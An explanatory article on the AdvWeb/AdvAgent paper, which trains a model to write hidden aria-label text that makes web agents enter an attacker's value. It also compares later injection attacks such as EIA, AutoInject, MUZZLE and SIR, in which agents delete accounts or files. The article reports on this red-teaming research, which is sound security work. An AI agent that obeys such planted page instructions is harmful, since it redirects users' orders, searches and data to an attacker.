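# AdvWeb (AdvAgent): a trained attacker that hides instructions in web pages to redirect AI web agents

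## Web agents, hidden page text and the attacker the paper assumes

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and selects on them to carry out a user's request, such as booking a flight or looking up a drug. Anyone who can write to a page can therefore put text in front of the agent, including in parts of the page's code that human visitors don't see. AdvWeb, later renamed AdvAgent, automates this kind of attack. It trains a language model to write short texts, hides them in web pages, and counts how often an agent then enters the attacker's value instead of the one the user asked for. This is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does.

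Xu, Kang and colleagues first described the method in *AdvWeb* on 22 October 2024. They revised the paper a week later and twice more in the last days of May 2025, and its title is now *AdvAgent: Controllable Blackbox Red-teaming on Web Agents*. They published it under that title in July 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Papers that cite the early version still call the method AdvWeb.

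### How hidden text reaches the agent

AdvWeb attacked SeeAct, a web agent that Zheng, Gou and colleagues introduced in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024). They built SeeAct around GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model (VLM), meaning that it takes both images and text as input. Huan Sun of Ohio State University co-authored both the SeeAct and AdvWeb papers.

A web page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws it, can be much longer than a language model needs to choose an action. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the code for a page with 423 elements (buttons, text boxes, links and so on) takes up 186,490 tokens, the units of text a language model processes, while a screenshot takes up 1,445. SeeAct therefore starts from the screenshot. In its first stage, action generation, the model receives the user's request, a list of the actions so far and the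 screenshot, but none of the page's code. It then describes the next step in ordinary English. If the user asks to rent a truck at the lowest rate, for instance, the model might write that the next step is to click the "Find Your Truck" button.

A browser can't act on an English sentence, so the second stage, grounding, has to identify the exact element to click or type into. Of the methods Zheng and colleagues tried, a multiple-choice question worked best. A small ranking model picks the 50 most likely elements from the page's code. SeeAct lists them in groups of up to 17, showing a snippet of each element's HTML, and GPT-4V chooses the one that matches its earlier description.

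Hidden text reaches the agent here. Text that the browser doesn't draw is missing from the screenshot, so the first stage goes ahead as if the page were clean. But an element's HTML includes labels and other attributes that never appear on screen, and some of these end up in the answer options. Several options in the example that Zheng and colleagues print break off mid-phrase, so a long hidden text might lose its ending. That evidently didn't happen in Xu and colleagues' printed example, where the agent types the name of the attacker's target even though it comes at the very end of the hidden label.

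GPT-4V's first-stage output already describes what to type, and Zheng and colleagues remark that a program could extract the value from that description reasonably well. Their second-stage multiple-choice prompt nevertheless requires the model to give the value again, along with the letter of an element and an action. If SeeAct had kept the value from the first stage, hidden text could still have drawn the agent to the wrong box, but it would have had no obvious way to change what the agent typed there.

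The weakness also depends on the multiple-choice method. In one alternative, SeeAct draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and the model picks a number without reading any code, so hidden text would hardly reach it. But builders of agents in 2024 had a good reason to give the model the code, because on a sample of 30 tasks from each test set, the numbered boxes gave a correct step only 14% to 24% of the time, against 33% to 42% for the multiple-choice question.

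### What the attack changes

Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them instead of the user's. The attacker never talks to the system directly. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to 2023 work by Kai Greshake and colleagues.

AdvAgent considers a narrow attack that changes only the argument of an agent's action. Xu and colleagues write each action as a triplet (o, r, e), where o is the operation, r is its argument and e is the HTML element. On a trading site, for example, the agent types (o) "Microsoft" (r) into the box for stock names (e). The attacker wants the agent to perform (o, r_adv, e) instead, where r_adv is the attacker's argument. In the paper's running example, the agent types "NVIDIA" and orders NVIDIA shares instead of Microsoft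 shares. In another, a user asks about the side effects of Tylenol and the agent searches for those of aspirin.

The test case behind the share order doesn't show an agent spending anyone's money. The request printed in the AdvWeb paper is to create a portfolio called Tech Stocks and add one unit of Microsoft to it. On many finance sites, that would only create a list for following prices, though the mechanism of the attack is the same.

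Keeping o and e fixed makes the attack hard to notice, because the agent still does more or less what the user expected. It also limits what the attacker can change. In SeeAct, a click has no argument (the prompt requires "None"), so the attacker can change only what the agent types or selects from a menu. A menu selection presumably has to be one of the listed options.

Environmental Injection Attack (EIA) appeared in September 2024, a month before AdvWeb, and seven of AdvAgent's eight authors had worked on it. It also targeted SeeAct, in its default setup, where the first stage receives only the screenshot and the second selects from multiple-choice options. To steal personal data, Liao and colleagues added invisible form fields to copies of real web pages. Each field had a line of text presenting it as the right place for a detail such as the recipient's name. They tested the attack on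 177 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of human-written tasks on real websites. With GPT-4V, the agent typed the personal detail into the false field in up to 70% of cases.

Liao and colleagues then tried to obtain the user's whole request, but this never worked with invisible text. The agent often chose the false field but still typed what it had planned to type, because the first stage had already written a normal description from a clean screenshot and the second stage mostly followed it. When the researchers made the text faintly visible, at 20% opacity, GPT-4V leaked the full request in at most 16% of cases.

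In EIA, invisible text could change where the agent typed but not what it typed, whereas AdvAgent depends on changing what it types. The size of the request probably explains this difference more than training does. Typing out one's entire instructions in a box for a name is strange and has nothing to do with the task, while typing "NVIDIA" in a box for stock names differs from the first stage's description by only one word. Training might still play a part, since Liao and colleagues wrote their texts by hand, but in later tests by Xu and colleagues, some texts without such training also got the agent to swap one name for another fairly often.

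### What the attacker can see and do

Xu and colleagues call their attack black-box, stealthy and controllable, and they give each word a definition that is narrower than its everyday meaning.

"Black-box" means the attacker has no access to the agent's code, the weights of the model behind it or the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. This fits most commercial agents, whose makers keep all three private. The attacker can only change the page's HTML, from h to h_adv.

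But the attacker does need to see how the agent responds. The training method learns from texts that worked and texts that failed, and Xu and colleagues list the need to collect this feedback from the victim agent beforehand as a limitation. This was easy with SeeAct because its code is public and OpenAI sold access to GPT-4V. With a company's closed agent, the attacker would have to run many trials through the product itself, and the company might notice.

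The attacker also has to know where to put the text. In the experiments, it goes on the correct element for the task, which the researchers could look up because Mind2Web records the right action for every step. A real attacker would have to guess. That is easy on a page with one search box, but it could be hard on a long form when requests differ from user to user.

AdvWeb requires the page to look exactly the same before and after the attack, or I(h) = I(h_adv), where I(h) is the image that a browser draws from the code h, and h_adv is the code after the attack. AdvWeb achieves this by writing the text into an attribute of an existing element, normally aria-label, which browsers don't display. This is cleaner than EIA, whose invisible fields still took up room and sometimes left a white gap on the page. AdvWeb also tests the id attribute. This seems less likely to keep the page looking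 the same, because stylesheets and scripts often find an element by its id, so changing it on a live page could alter how the element looks or stop it from working.

Even when the equation holds exactly, people can still notice the attack. Screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users, use the aria-label attribute to name elements, so a blind visitor could hear the attacker's instructions in full. Anyone who opens the page's source code would find a sentence in plain English addressed to an AI system. A user who watches the agent work would also see "NVIDIA" appear in the box, since the equation compares the page with and without the hidden text and does not cover the page after the agent has typed.

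How much an attacker gains from keeping the page's appearance unchanged therefore depends on who is looking. Liao and colleagues point out that a user who books a flight through an agent while driving can't supervise it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *AdInject*, arguing that if agents are meant to work without supervision, it matters less whether people can see the injected text. An unchanged appearance helps most against people who view the page without monitoring the agent, such as the site's honest staff and ordinary visitors.

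Controllability means that the attacker can switch to a new target without running more trials on the agent. Xu and colleagues write this as a function D(h_adv, r_adv, r'_adv), which takes the altered page, the old target and the new target, and returns a page that makes the agent enter the new target. In practice, D is a find-and-replace. To switch the target from NVIDIA to Apple, the attacker replaces one name with the other. The replacement has to stay inside the hidden text, because a trading page may well mention NVIDIA in its visible text too, and changing that would break the stealthiness condition.

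The definition lets D change only the argument, from (o, r_adv, e) to (o, r'_adv, e). D can't turn a purchase into a sale if the site has a separate button for selling, because that button is a different element, and it can't raise the number of shares if the quantity goes in its own box. For either change, the attacker would need another hidden text in another place. The definition also requires the attack to succeed on the new page. Find-and-replace can't guarantee this, so only testing can show whether an attack is controllable in this sense.

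### Who could edit the page

AdvWeb assumes an attacker who can change the HTML of a site that people use. It describes the same two ways of doing this as EIA. A site's own developer could add the text for profit during routine maintenance, or an honest developer could build the site with a library that someone else has contaminated. Both papers cite XZ Utils, a widely used Linux library in which a backdoor was found in 2024, as an example of the second.

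Wang and colleagues argued in May 2025 that such assumptions are too strong. In their view, research on attacks against web agents relies on direct changes to HTML, knowledge of what the user wants or access to the model's parameters, which real attackers seldom have. They cite AdvWeb among the attacks that inject invisible content. Their own attacker buys an ad, which can hold text, images and a link but can't hide anything in the rest of the page. The attacker also never gets to interact with the agent, which is a much stricter reading of "black-box". In most of their tests, agents clicked more than 60% of the time on visible ads whose text said they had to click to continue.

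The complaint about model parameters doesn't apply to AdvAgent, which uses none. The complaint about the user's intentions applies only partly. Wang and colleagues explicitly direct it at a different attack, which uses pop-up windows. In Xu and colleagues' training formula, the hidden text depends on the page's code, not on the user's request, and the label in the share example doesn't need to mention Microsoft. The attacker does have to know that users type a company's name into this box, but the page itself shows that. AdInject uses similar information in an optional step, where a model guesses what visitors probably want from a site's home page.

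The complaint about direct changes to HTML is harder to answer, and the malicious developer scenario answers it better than the contaminated library one. A malicious developer can edit the page and knows what every box on it is for. The author of a contaminated library can reach many pages but has never seen most of them, and a hidden "NVIDIA" label is useless on a site that sells shoes. The XZ Utils case shows that attackers do get into trusted libraries, but they put a backdoor in a compression tool, which is quite different from hiding a sentence in a web form.

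It is also unclear why a malicious developer would bother to attack the agent. Someone who controls a broker's pages could write a script that swaps the company's name when the user submits the order, and it would work on human customers too. Responding to a similar question about EIA, Liao and colleagues granted that ordinary malicious scripts can steal whatever a user types into a field, but argued that only an agent can leak the user's full request, because it never appears on the page. That argument doesn't apply to AdvAgent, because the value it changes does pass through the page.

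One possible defense of the developer scenario is that a hidden label is harder to catch than a script. When Liao and colleagues ran their altered pages through VirusTotal, a malware scanner, it flagged none of them. They attributed this to scanners looking for malicious code, while the injected content was harmless-looking language. A label might also get past a code review that would stop a script. This makes the scenario plausible for someone with limited access who is afraid of being caught, but less so for someone who runs the whole site. In AdInject, by contrast, the attacker gets access easily by buying an ad and controls everything on the page that opens after the click, but the ad can't change the box where the user's order goes, which is still on the broker's page.

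## How the attacking model is trained

An attacker who can edit the broker's page still has to find words that the agent will follow. Xu and colleagues automate this search. GPT-4 writes many candidate texts, which the researchers try on the agent. A smaller model, which they call the adversarial prompter, then learns from the results to write texts for new pages.

### Collecting successes and failures

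An attacker could change anything in a page's code, but most changes would do nothing, show up on screen or break the page. Xu and colleagues narrow the search to the wording of a short text, q, which they always put on the correct element, in an attribute that browsers don't display. The text must include a placeholder, {target_argument}, so that the target's name can be inserted by find-and-replace.

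The researchers split 440 Mind2Web tasks from finance, medical, housing and cooking sites into 240 for training and 200 for testing. For each training task, GPT-4 wrote 10 candidate texts, or 2,400 in all. It received a one-sentence message stating the goal of misleading a web agent, then a second message that supplied the page's HTML and asked for a text containing the placeholder. It did not see the user's request or any successful attacks. To get varied texts, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1.

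They then ran SeeAct on each altered page and compared the agent's action with the one they wanted. A text counts as a success only if the operation, the argument and the element all match exactly. If the agent finds the right box but types "Microsoft" instead of "NVIDIA", the text fails, and it would presumably also fail if the agent typed "NVIDIA Corporation".

### Imitating the successes

The adversarial prompter starts out as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate the texts that worked. Writing q⁺ for a successful text, the loss that training tries to reduce is

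L_SFT(θ) = −E_h Σ_i log π_θ(q_i⁺ | h)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, h for the page's code, and π_θ(q | h) for the probability that the model with those weights writes the text q when given h. The sum Σ_i runs over the successful texts for a page, and E_h is the average over pages. The logarithm of a probability is negative and rises toward zero as the probability increases, so the minus sign makes the loss fall as the model becomes more likely to write the successful texts.

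This formula doesn't include the failures. That is a problem when a failed text closely resembles a successful one, because making the successful text more likely will probably make the failed one more likely too.

### Comparing successes with failures

The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It trains on pairs of texts, one better than the other. In AdvAgent, the better text is a success, q⁺, and the worse one is a failure, q⁻, on the same page:

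L_DPO(θ) = −E_h Σ_i,j log σ( β log [π_θ(q_i⁺ | h) / π_ref(q_i⁺ | h)] − β log [π_θ(q_j⁻ | h) / π_ref(q_j⁻ | h)] )

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT. Each fraction measures how much more likely a text has become since then, and its logarithm, the log-ratio, is zero when that probability hasn't changed. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The sum covers every pair of a success i and a failure j.

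An example with made-up log-ratios shows how the loss changes for one pair. Xu and colleagues don't give their β, so the example uses 0.1, the usual value in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. At the start of DPO, the model is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the successful text's log-ratio to +2, making that text about 7.4 times as likely as before, and lowers the failed text's log-ratio to −1, making that text about 0.37 times as likely. The margin inside σ is then 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55.

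Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's influence on each update is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.43 in this example. This influence shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong or barely gets right.

The formula comes from a standard problem in reinforcement learning, in which a model should earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from a reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem. In AdvAgent's notation, the best model for a reward r(h, q) satisfies

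π(q | h) = π_ref(q | h) · exp(r(h, q)/β) / Z(h)

where Z(h) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(h, q) = β log [π(q | h)/π_ref(q | h)] + β log Z(h). Nobody can compute Z(h) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it is the same for any two texts on the same page, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin in the loss. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the first of two texts is the better one with probability σ(difference in reward), and DPO trains the model to make the observed results as probable as possible.

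Each pair combines a successful and a failed text from the same page, so a page yields more pairs when its results are more evenly mixed. If 6 of GPT-4's 10 candidates for a page worked and 4 failed, the page yields 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. A page with 9 successes and 1 failure yields 9, and a page where all 10 worked or all 10 failed yields none. Pages with only failures provide no examples for SFT either, so the adversarial prompter learns nothing directly from them, though they are presumably the hardest. This could matter a lot, since Xu and colleagues describe successes as sparse.

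The 24 pairs still come from only 10 trials. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems and found that pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one did not work substantially better than picking a single pair at random. They also had to skip problems that the model always got right or always got wrong.

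Xu and colleagues say they added the SFT stage because reinforcement learning is unstable, but the stage also gives DPO a suitable reference model. GPT-4 wrote the texts, and a Mistral model without SFT might assign many of them a very low probability. When no model fine-tuned on the source of the pairs is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred outputs, which the SFT stage does.

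### What the failures add

Xu and colleagues give two pairs of hidden texts, each pair differing by one word. All the texts are disguised as corrections from the user. On the finance site, a text containing "you made a mistake on my target" fails, and the agent types Microsoft's stock symbol. When "I" replaces "you", the agent types Apple's. On the medical site, a similar text changes a search for Tylenol to one for aspirin only when it includes the word "previous".

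One possible reason for this is that a user who admits a mistake is changing the request, whereas an agent told that it made a mistake could check the request and find that it hadn't. The word "previous" might also make it clearer that the old target no longer applies. These are guesses, and some of the difference could be chance, since only one result is printed for each text and the agent may not always act the same way on the same page.

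DPO is well suited to learning from pairs like these. The log-probability a language model gives a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The tokens before the first difference are identical in the two texts, so their log-probabilities cancel in the margin. The training signal comes from the word that differs and from its effect on the words after it. SFT, by contrast, trains the model to imitate every word of a successful text, whether or not that word helped.

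Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the second stage by attacking SeeAct, running on GPT-4V, with the adversarial prompter as it stood after each stage. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the agent's action exactly matched the one the attacker wanted. Across the four kinds of site, it averaged 69.5% with SFT alone and 97.5% with DPO added. The largest gain was on cooking sites, from 49.2% to 98.0%. The average for the other three kinds must therefore have risen from about 76% to about 97%.

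A gain of 28 points on 200 test tasks is far too large to be luck, but the failures may not account for all of it. The DPO stage also gives the model more training on the same successes, and the comparison doesn't include a model that had an equally long second round of SFT. DPO may also mostly have moved the model towards one kind of apology that works on many pages, rather than teaching it to tailor a text to each page. The printed texts for the finance and medical sites are worded almost identically, which fits this simpler explanation, but two chosen examples aren't enough to confirm it.

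### Whether this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback

Xu and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), but the label fits loosely at best. In the usual version, a language model picks the better of two outputs. Its choices are used to train a reward model, and a third model then learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this version on summaries and chatbot replies in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

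In AdvAgent, the researchers get feedback by comparing the agent's action with a target action, instead of asking an AI model to judge the result. This avoids some errors that judges make. Lee and colleagues found, for example, that the order of two outputs could sway the judging model, so they asked it twice, with the order reversed the second time. But requiring an exact match gives no partial credit, so a text that made the agent hesitate counts as a failure, just like one the agent ignored completely.

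The "reinforcement learning" half is also debatable. Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free", but it pursues the same mathematical objective as reinforcement learning, and Lanchantin and colleagues count it among reinforcement learning methods. AdvAgent lacks the cycle of trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. The Mistral model never attacks an agent during training. It learns from a fixed set of texts that GPT-4 wrote beforehand, and if DPO leads it towards new phrasing, it gets no feedback on whether the phrasing works.

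Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that an attacker learning from the agent's responses as they come in might find deeper weaknesses. Lanchantin and colleagues' results give some idea of how much offline training loses, though they concern mathematics, not attacks. Their starting model solved 47.4% of the problems in one test. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, and DPO on answers from the constantly updated model raised it to 58.7%. Updating the model that wrote the answers only once every 100 training steps did just as well, at 58.9%. An attacker might therefore get most of the benefit from a few extra rounds of trials. There was little left to gain against GPT-4V, but there would be more to gain against a more resistant agent.

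Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Genesis*, object more strongly that offline training produces "static attackers incapable of adaptation". That's true of the finished model, although it could be retrained on new trials. Their system adapts without changing any model's weights. A language model scores each failed attempt from 1 to 9 for how close it came, and another step turns the attempt into a written strategy or code for later attacks.

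### AutoInject and training on live feedback

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, which does train the attacking model while it attacks. The victims are agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents use tools such as email and banking functions and a program checks whether they carried out the attacker's task. The attacker is Qwen2.5-1.5B, about a fifth the size of AdvAgent's attacking model. It writes a group of texts, the victim runs with each one, and the attacker becomes more likely to write the ones that scored above the group's average.

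If every text in a group fails, they all get the same score and the attacker learns nothing from them, much as a page with only failures yields no DPO pairs. Chen and colleagues address this by having GPT-4o-mini compare each new text with the best one so far. Its estimate of whether the new text is more promising becomes part of the reward, so the attacker can improve even before its first success. The term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" therefore fits AutoInject better than AdvAgent, although AutoInject's reward also includes the actual result of the attack and, where available, whether the agent finished the user's own task.

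On the full benchmark, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6% for the best handwritten templates. Part of that gap exists because AutoInject could make up to 260 attempts for each combination of user task and attack goal, while a template has fixed wording.

A better test of the training is to freeze the small model's weights while it keeps proposing texts. On the banking tasks, this lowered the success rate from 97.7% to 88.3% against GPT-4.1-nano, and from 36.6% to 19.4% against GPT-5-nano. So an untrained model with enough attempts could succeed against the weaker model most of the time, but training nearly doubled the success rate against the stronger one.

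AutoInject's main setup requires the victim agent's response to every attempt on the task being attacked. AdvAgent needs its 2,400 trials beforehand, but can then write a text for an unfamiliar page without contacting the agent again. This suits an attacker who gets one chance to edit a page without being noticed. Developers testing their own agents don't need secrecy, and *GPT-Red* (2026) describes attackers trained on live feedback for such testing.

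## What the success rates measure and how far they carry over

Xu and colleagues tested the trained adversarial prompter on the 200 held-out Mind2Web tasks, which they chose because a wrong action could do serious harm. SeeAct took one step on each altered page, and they judged whether the attack succeeded by the same exact-match rule they used in training.

The attack success rate averaged 97.5% when SeeAct ran on GPT-4V and 99.8% when it ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The first two rows of the table show the percentages for each type of site. The other rows come from follow-up tests in which the researchers took attacks that had already succeeded and changed one thing.

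| Test by Xu and colleagues | Finance | Medical | Housing | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 100.0 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| New target, GPT-4V | 100.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| New target, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Another HTML attribute, GPT-4V | 98.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
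| Another position, GPT-4V | 26.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 71.0 |
| Texts from GPT-4V used on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

The rates in the first two rows can't come from a single attempt at each of the 200 tasks. Getting a rate of 99.2% on finance sites takes at least 118 attempts, and the other three rates for GPT-4V take at least 108 more in total. All of these rates are multiples of 0.4%, which would fit 250 attempts per type of site, perhaps five at each of 50 tasks. Repeated attempts at one task probably tend to turn out the same way, so they add less certainty than attempts at new tasks would, though this hardly matters when the results are so close to 100%.

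More surprisingly, the attack succeeds much more often than SeeAct normally gets a step right. In its developers' small tests, the multiple-choice version got only 33% to 42% of steps right. At that rate, SeeAct's ordinary mistakes would spoil more than half of the attacks. Perhaps the steps in Xu and colleagues' test were easier. The hidden text might also help the agent find the right box, because a label with an instruction to type "NVIDIA" makes one answer option stand out. If so, some of the successes are on steps that the agent would have got wrong without the attack, and the ASR is not simply the share of correct actions that the attack corrupts.

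### Weak and strong baselines

The 2024 version of the paper compared the method with four others, all of which scored 0% on every type of site with both models. All four are jailbreaks, built to make a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. GCG, for example, uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model start its answer by agreeing. But SeeAct doesn't refuse to type "NVIDIA" into a box. The attacker needs to make it type one harmless name instead of another, which jailbreaks aren't designed to do.

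Xu and colleagues used two of the baselines, GCG and the similar AutoDAN, to optimize strings against LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, and then tried those strings on SeeAct. These methods therefore got no feedback from the agent they were attacking, while AdvWeb learned from 2,400 trials. A third baseline, Catastrophic Jailbreak, changes the settings that control how a model picks its words. An attacker who can only edit a web page can't change those settings, and changing them wouldn't tell the agent which company to name. Scores of 0% for such methods are weak evidence that AdvWeb's training is effective.

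The 2025 version kept GCG, which still scored 0%, and added two baselines from research on attacking agents. Agent-Attack reached 45.4% on GPT-4V and 25.0% on Gemini. InjecAgent, a benchmark of handwritten injections by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, was the strongest baseline, with 64.3% and 28.0%. So text that nobody had tuned to SeeAct could redirect the agent almost two times in three when it ran on GPT-4V. AdvAgent's lead on that model falls from 97.5 points over the best jailbreak to 33 points over InjecAgent.

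Most of those 33 points come from the second stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, which trains the adversarial prompter to imitate successful texts, it reached 69.5% on GPT-4V. That is only about 5 points more than InjecAgent's handwritten text, and a gap that small could be chance on 200 tasks.

A useful extra baseline would be to paste the text that worked most often during training, unchanged, onto every test page. If it succeeded close to 97.5% of the time, the attacker would need the 2,400 trials but not the trained model.

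AdvAgent's lead over InjecAgent is much larger on Gemini, at about 72 points. Gemini looked more resistant than GPT-4V to both sets of injection texts from earlier research, but AdvAgent succeeded slightly more often on Gemini. A developer who had tested only with the earlier texts would have wrongly concluded that Gemini was the safer choice.

### Four meanings of transfer

In the follow-up tests, Xu and colleagues changed the attacker's target, the attribute that holds the text, the position of the text or the model behind the agent. They call several of these changes "transfer", but the results differ too much to support a single conclusion about transfer.

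All of these rates leave out the attacks that failed the first time, so estimating an attacker's overall success rate requires multiplying by the original success rate. For a new target on GPT-4V, that gives roughly 97.5% × 98.5%, or 96%. The correction is small here only because almost every original attack worked. An agent may also act differently when it sees the same page twice, so some successful attacks would fail on a second try even if nothing changed. Rerunning the same attacks unaltered would show how much of each drop comes from the change.

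AdvWeb tested controllability by using find-and-replace to switch attacks to a previously unseen target. The altered attacks worked 98.5% of the time on GPT-4V and every time on Gemini. This makes sense if the agent is persuaded by the pretended correction rather than by the name that follows it. Moving the text from the aria-label attribute to the id attribute also made little difference. Of 50 successful attacks per type of site, 97.0% still worked, and ordinary variation between runs could explain the few failures.

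The position of the text matters more. When the researchers moved it from after the element that the agent should act on to before it, the average success rate fell to 71.0%, which they still describe as high. But only 13 of 50 attacks still worked on finance sites, compared with 41 to 44 of 50 in each of the other domains. Text placed before an element may end up in the wrong one of SeeAct's answer options, which could explain a general drop but not why the drop was so much larger for finance. A real attacker may have to guess where the text should go and can't count on a slightly wrong position working, especially for a share order, the paper's own example.

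The attack mostly fails when the model changes. Xu and colleagues took 25 successful attacks on GPT-4V from each of four types of site and tried them on Gemini. Of the 100 attacks, 18 worked, 15 of them on medical sites. On the other three types of site, 3 of 75 worked, and none of the 25 on finance sites did. With so few attempts, the true rate for finance could be as high as about 11%.

An attacker who can't query the victim's model could train on another model and reuse the resulting texts, but these results make that unpromising. InjecAgent's handwritten texts reached 28.0% on Gemini without any training, so texts tuned to a different model did no better and possibly worse. A company that switches its agent to a different model might also disable existing hidden texts without knowing they were there. That protection lasts only until someone trains on the new model, since training with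 feedback from Gemini raised the rate to 99.8%. Even a text that works 4% of the time could redirect many agents if it is on a busy page.

None of the four tests covers a different agent that runs on the same model, which is the case an attacker would most like to know about. If a closed agent runs on a model that anyone can pay to use, an attacker could build their own agent with that model, train on it, and then attack the closed agent without practicing on it first.

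Zhang and colleagues found that general strategies carry over better than finished texts. A library of strategies that their Genesis system built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gave a success rate of 41.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A library built on Gemini itself gave 44.9%, and starting with no library gave 36.1%. However, Genesis allowed the attacker up to 10 attempts per task, with feedback on each.

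### From one step to a completed request

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their step-by-step measure doesn't fully capture the risk to a whole request. After the agent types "NVIDIA", for example, it may still have to pick the company from a list, enter a quantity and press a button. They chose the measure because web agents at the time completed relatively few requests from start to finish. This also gave users some protection, since an agent that can't complete an order for Microsoft shares probably can't complete one for NVIDIA shares either.

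The later steps also give the agent a chance to recover. Before each one, SeeAct takes a new screenshot, which would show "NVIDIA" while the user's request still names Microsoft. The model might notice the mismatch and fix it, or it might treat the entry as settled because its list of past actions includes typing that name. AdvAgent's test couldn't show which would happen. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test used frozen copies of web pages, which don't respond to what the agent does.

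In February 2026, Syros and colleagues published MUZZLE, an attack system they evaluated by judging whole runs. They used simulated websites that respond to clicks and store the results, including a forum, a marketplace and a site for managing software projects. MUZZLE observes the agent doing an ordinary task, then plants an instruction at a place on the agent's route where any user could post text. The agent then restarts the task. A language model classifies each run from its record, according to whether the agent ignored the instruction, adopted the attacker's goal without achieving it, or achieved it. For some goals, a program also checks the website directly. A person confirmed every completed attack.

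Their main test used an agent running on GPT-4o, with 11 combinations of user task and attack goal and five runs of each. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs but achieved it in only 18. When the goal was to add a webhook that would send a project's data to the attacker, the agent set out to do so in four of five runs but never finished the long form for creating one. In other failed runs, GPT-4o went back to the user's task before taking an irreversible step. For example, it set out to delete the user's forum account in all five runs but did so only once. GPT-4.1 set out to delete the account in four runs and did so in all four.

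Counting an attack as successful as soon as the agent began to obey would have more than doubled the successes with GPT-4o. The difference wouldn't necessarily be as large for AdvAgent. MUZZLE's goals require the agent to leave its task and go through several unfamiliar pages, while an agent given the wrong company name continues with the steps it was already following. It would therefore face fewer obstacles and have less reason to suspect anything.

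*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar gap with eight models on nine simulated websites. Programs checked the state of each site when the agent stopped, so an attack failed if the agent had undone the harmful change by then. Agents clicked on the attackers' pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the pop-up attacks achieved their goal in only 17.1%. Huang and colleagues cite AdvWeb but did not rerun it. They compared their adaptive attacker with one that picked valid attacks at random.

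Under the stricter condition in *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), an attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal and also completes the user's task in the same run, so that the user has less reason to look for trouble. Programs check both by inspecting the computer afterward. The attacks target agents that operate a whole computer, using instructions planted in a forum comment. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to install a program by following a forum thread, and the comment gets it to delete one of the user's files along the way.

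The extra condition made little difference to Xiong and colleagues' results. Deleting a file, for example, usually doesn't interfere with installing a program. With up to 10 attempts per case, they achieved both goals in 54% of cases on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, against 60% for the attacker's goal alone. On Claude Opus 4.8, both rates were 24%, and on Gemini 3.5 Flash they were 28% and 32%.

AdvAgent would nearly always score zero under this rule, however well it worked. Its attacker changes the user's task instead of adding a second action to it, and an agent that puts NVIDIA in the portfolio instead of Microsoft has not done what the user asked. A fair test of a whole request would check whether the agent finished every step correctly except for the one value that the attacker changed. It would also check whether the agent told the user which company it had chosen, because mentioning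 NVIDIA in the final message could undo much of the attack.

### An independent rerun

Of these four later papers, only Genesis (Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) reran AdvAgent. Genesis used 840 Mind2Web tasks from the same four types of site, 240 for training and 600 for testing. It kept the exact-match rule for a single step but counted a task as a success if any of 10 attempts worked, which should have made high scores easier to reach. The table compares its results for SeeAct, in percent, with those in the 2025 version of the AdvAgent paper.

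| Method | GPT-4V (Xu and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5 (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAgent | 97.5 | 99.8 | 43.6 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| InjecAgent | 64.3 | 28.0 | 25.3 | 20.3 | 10.8 |
| Agent-Attack | 45.4 | 25.0 | 15.1 | 12.2 | 6.5 |
| GCG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

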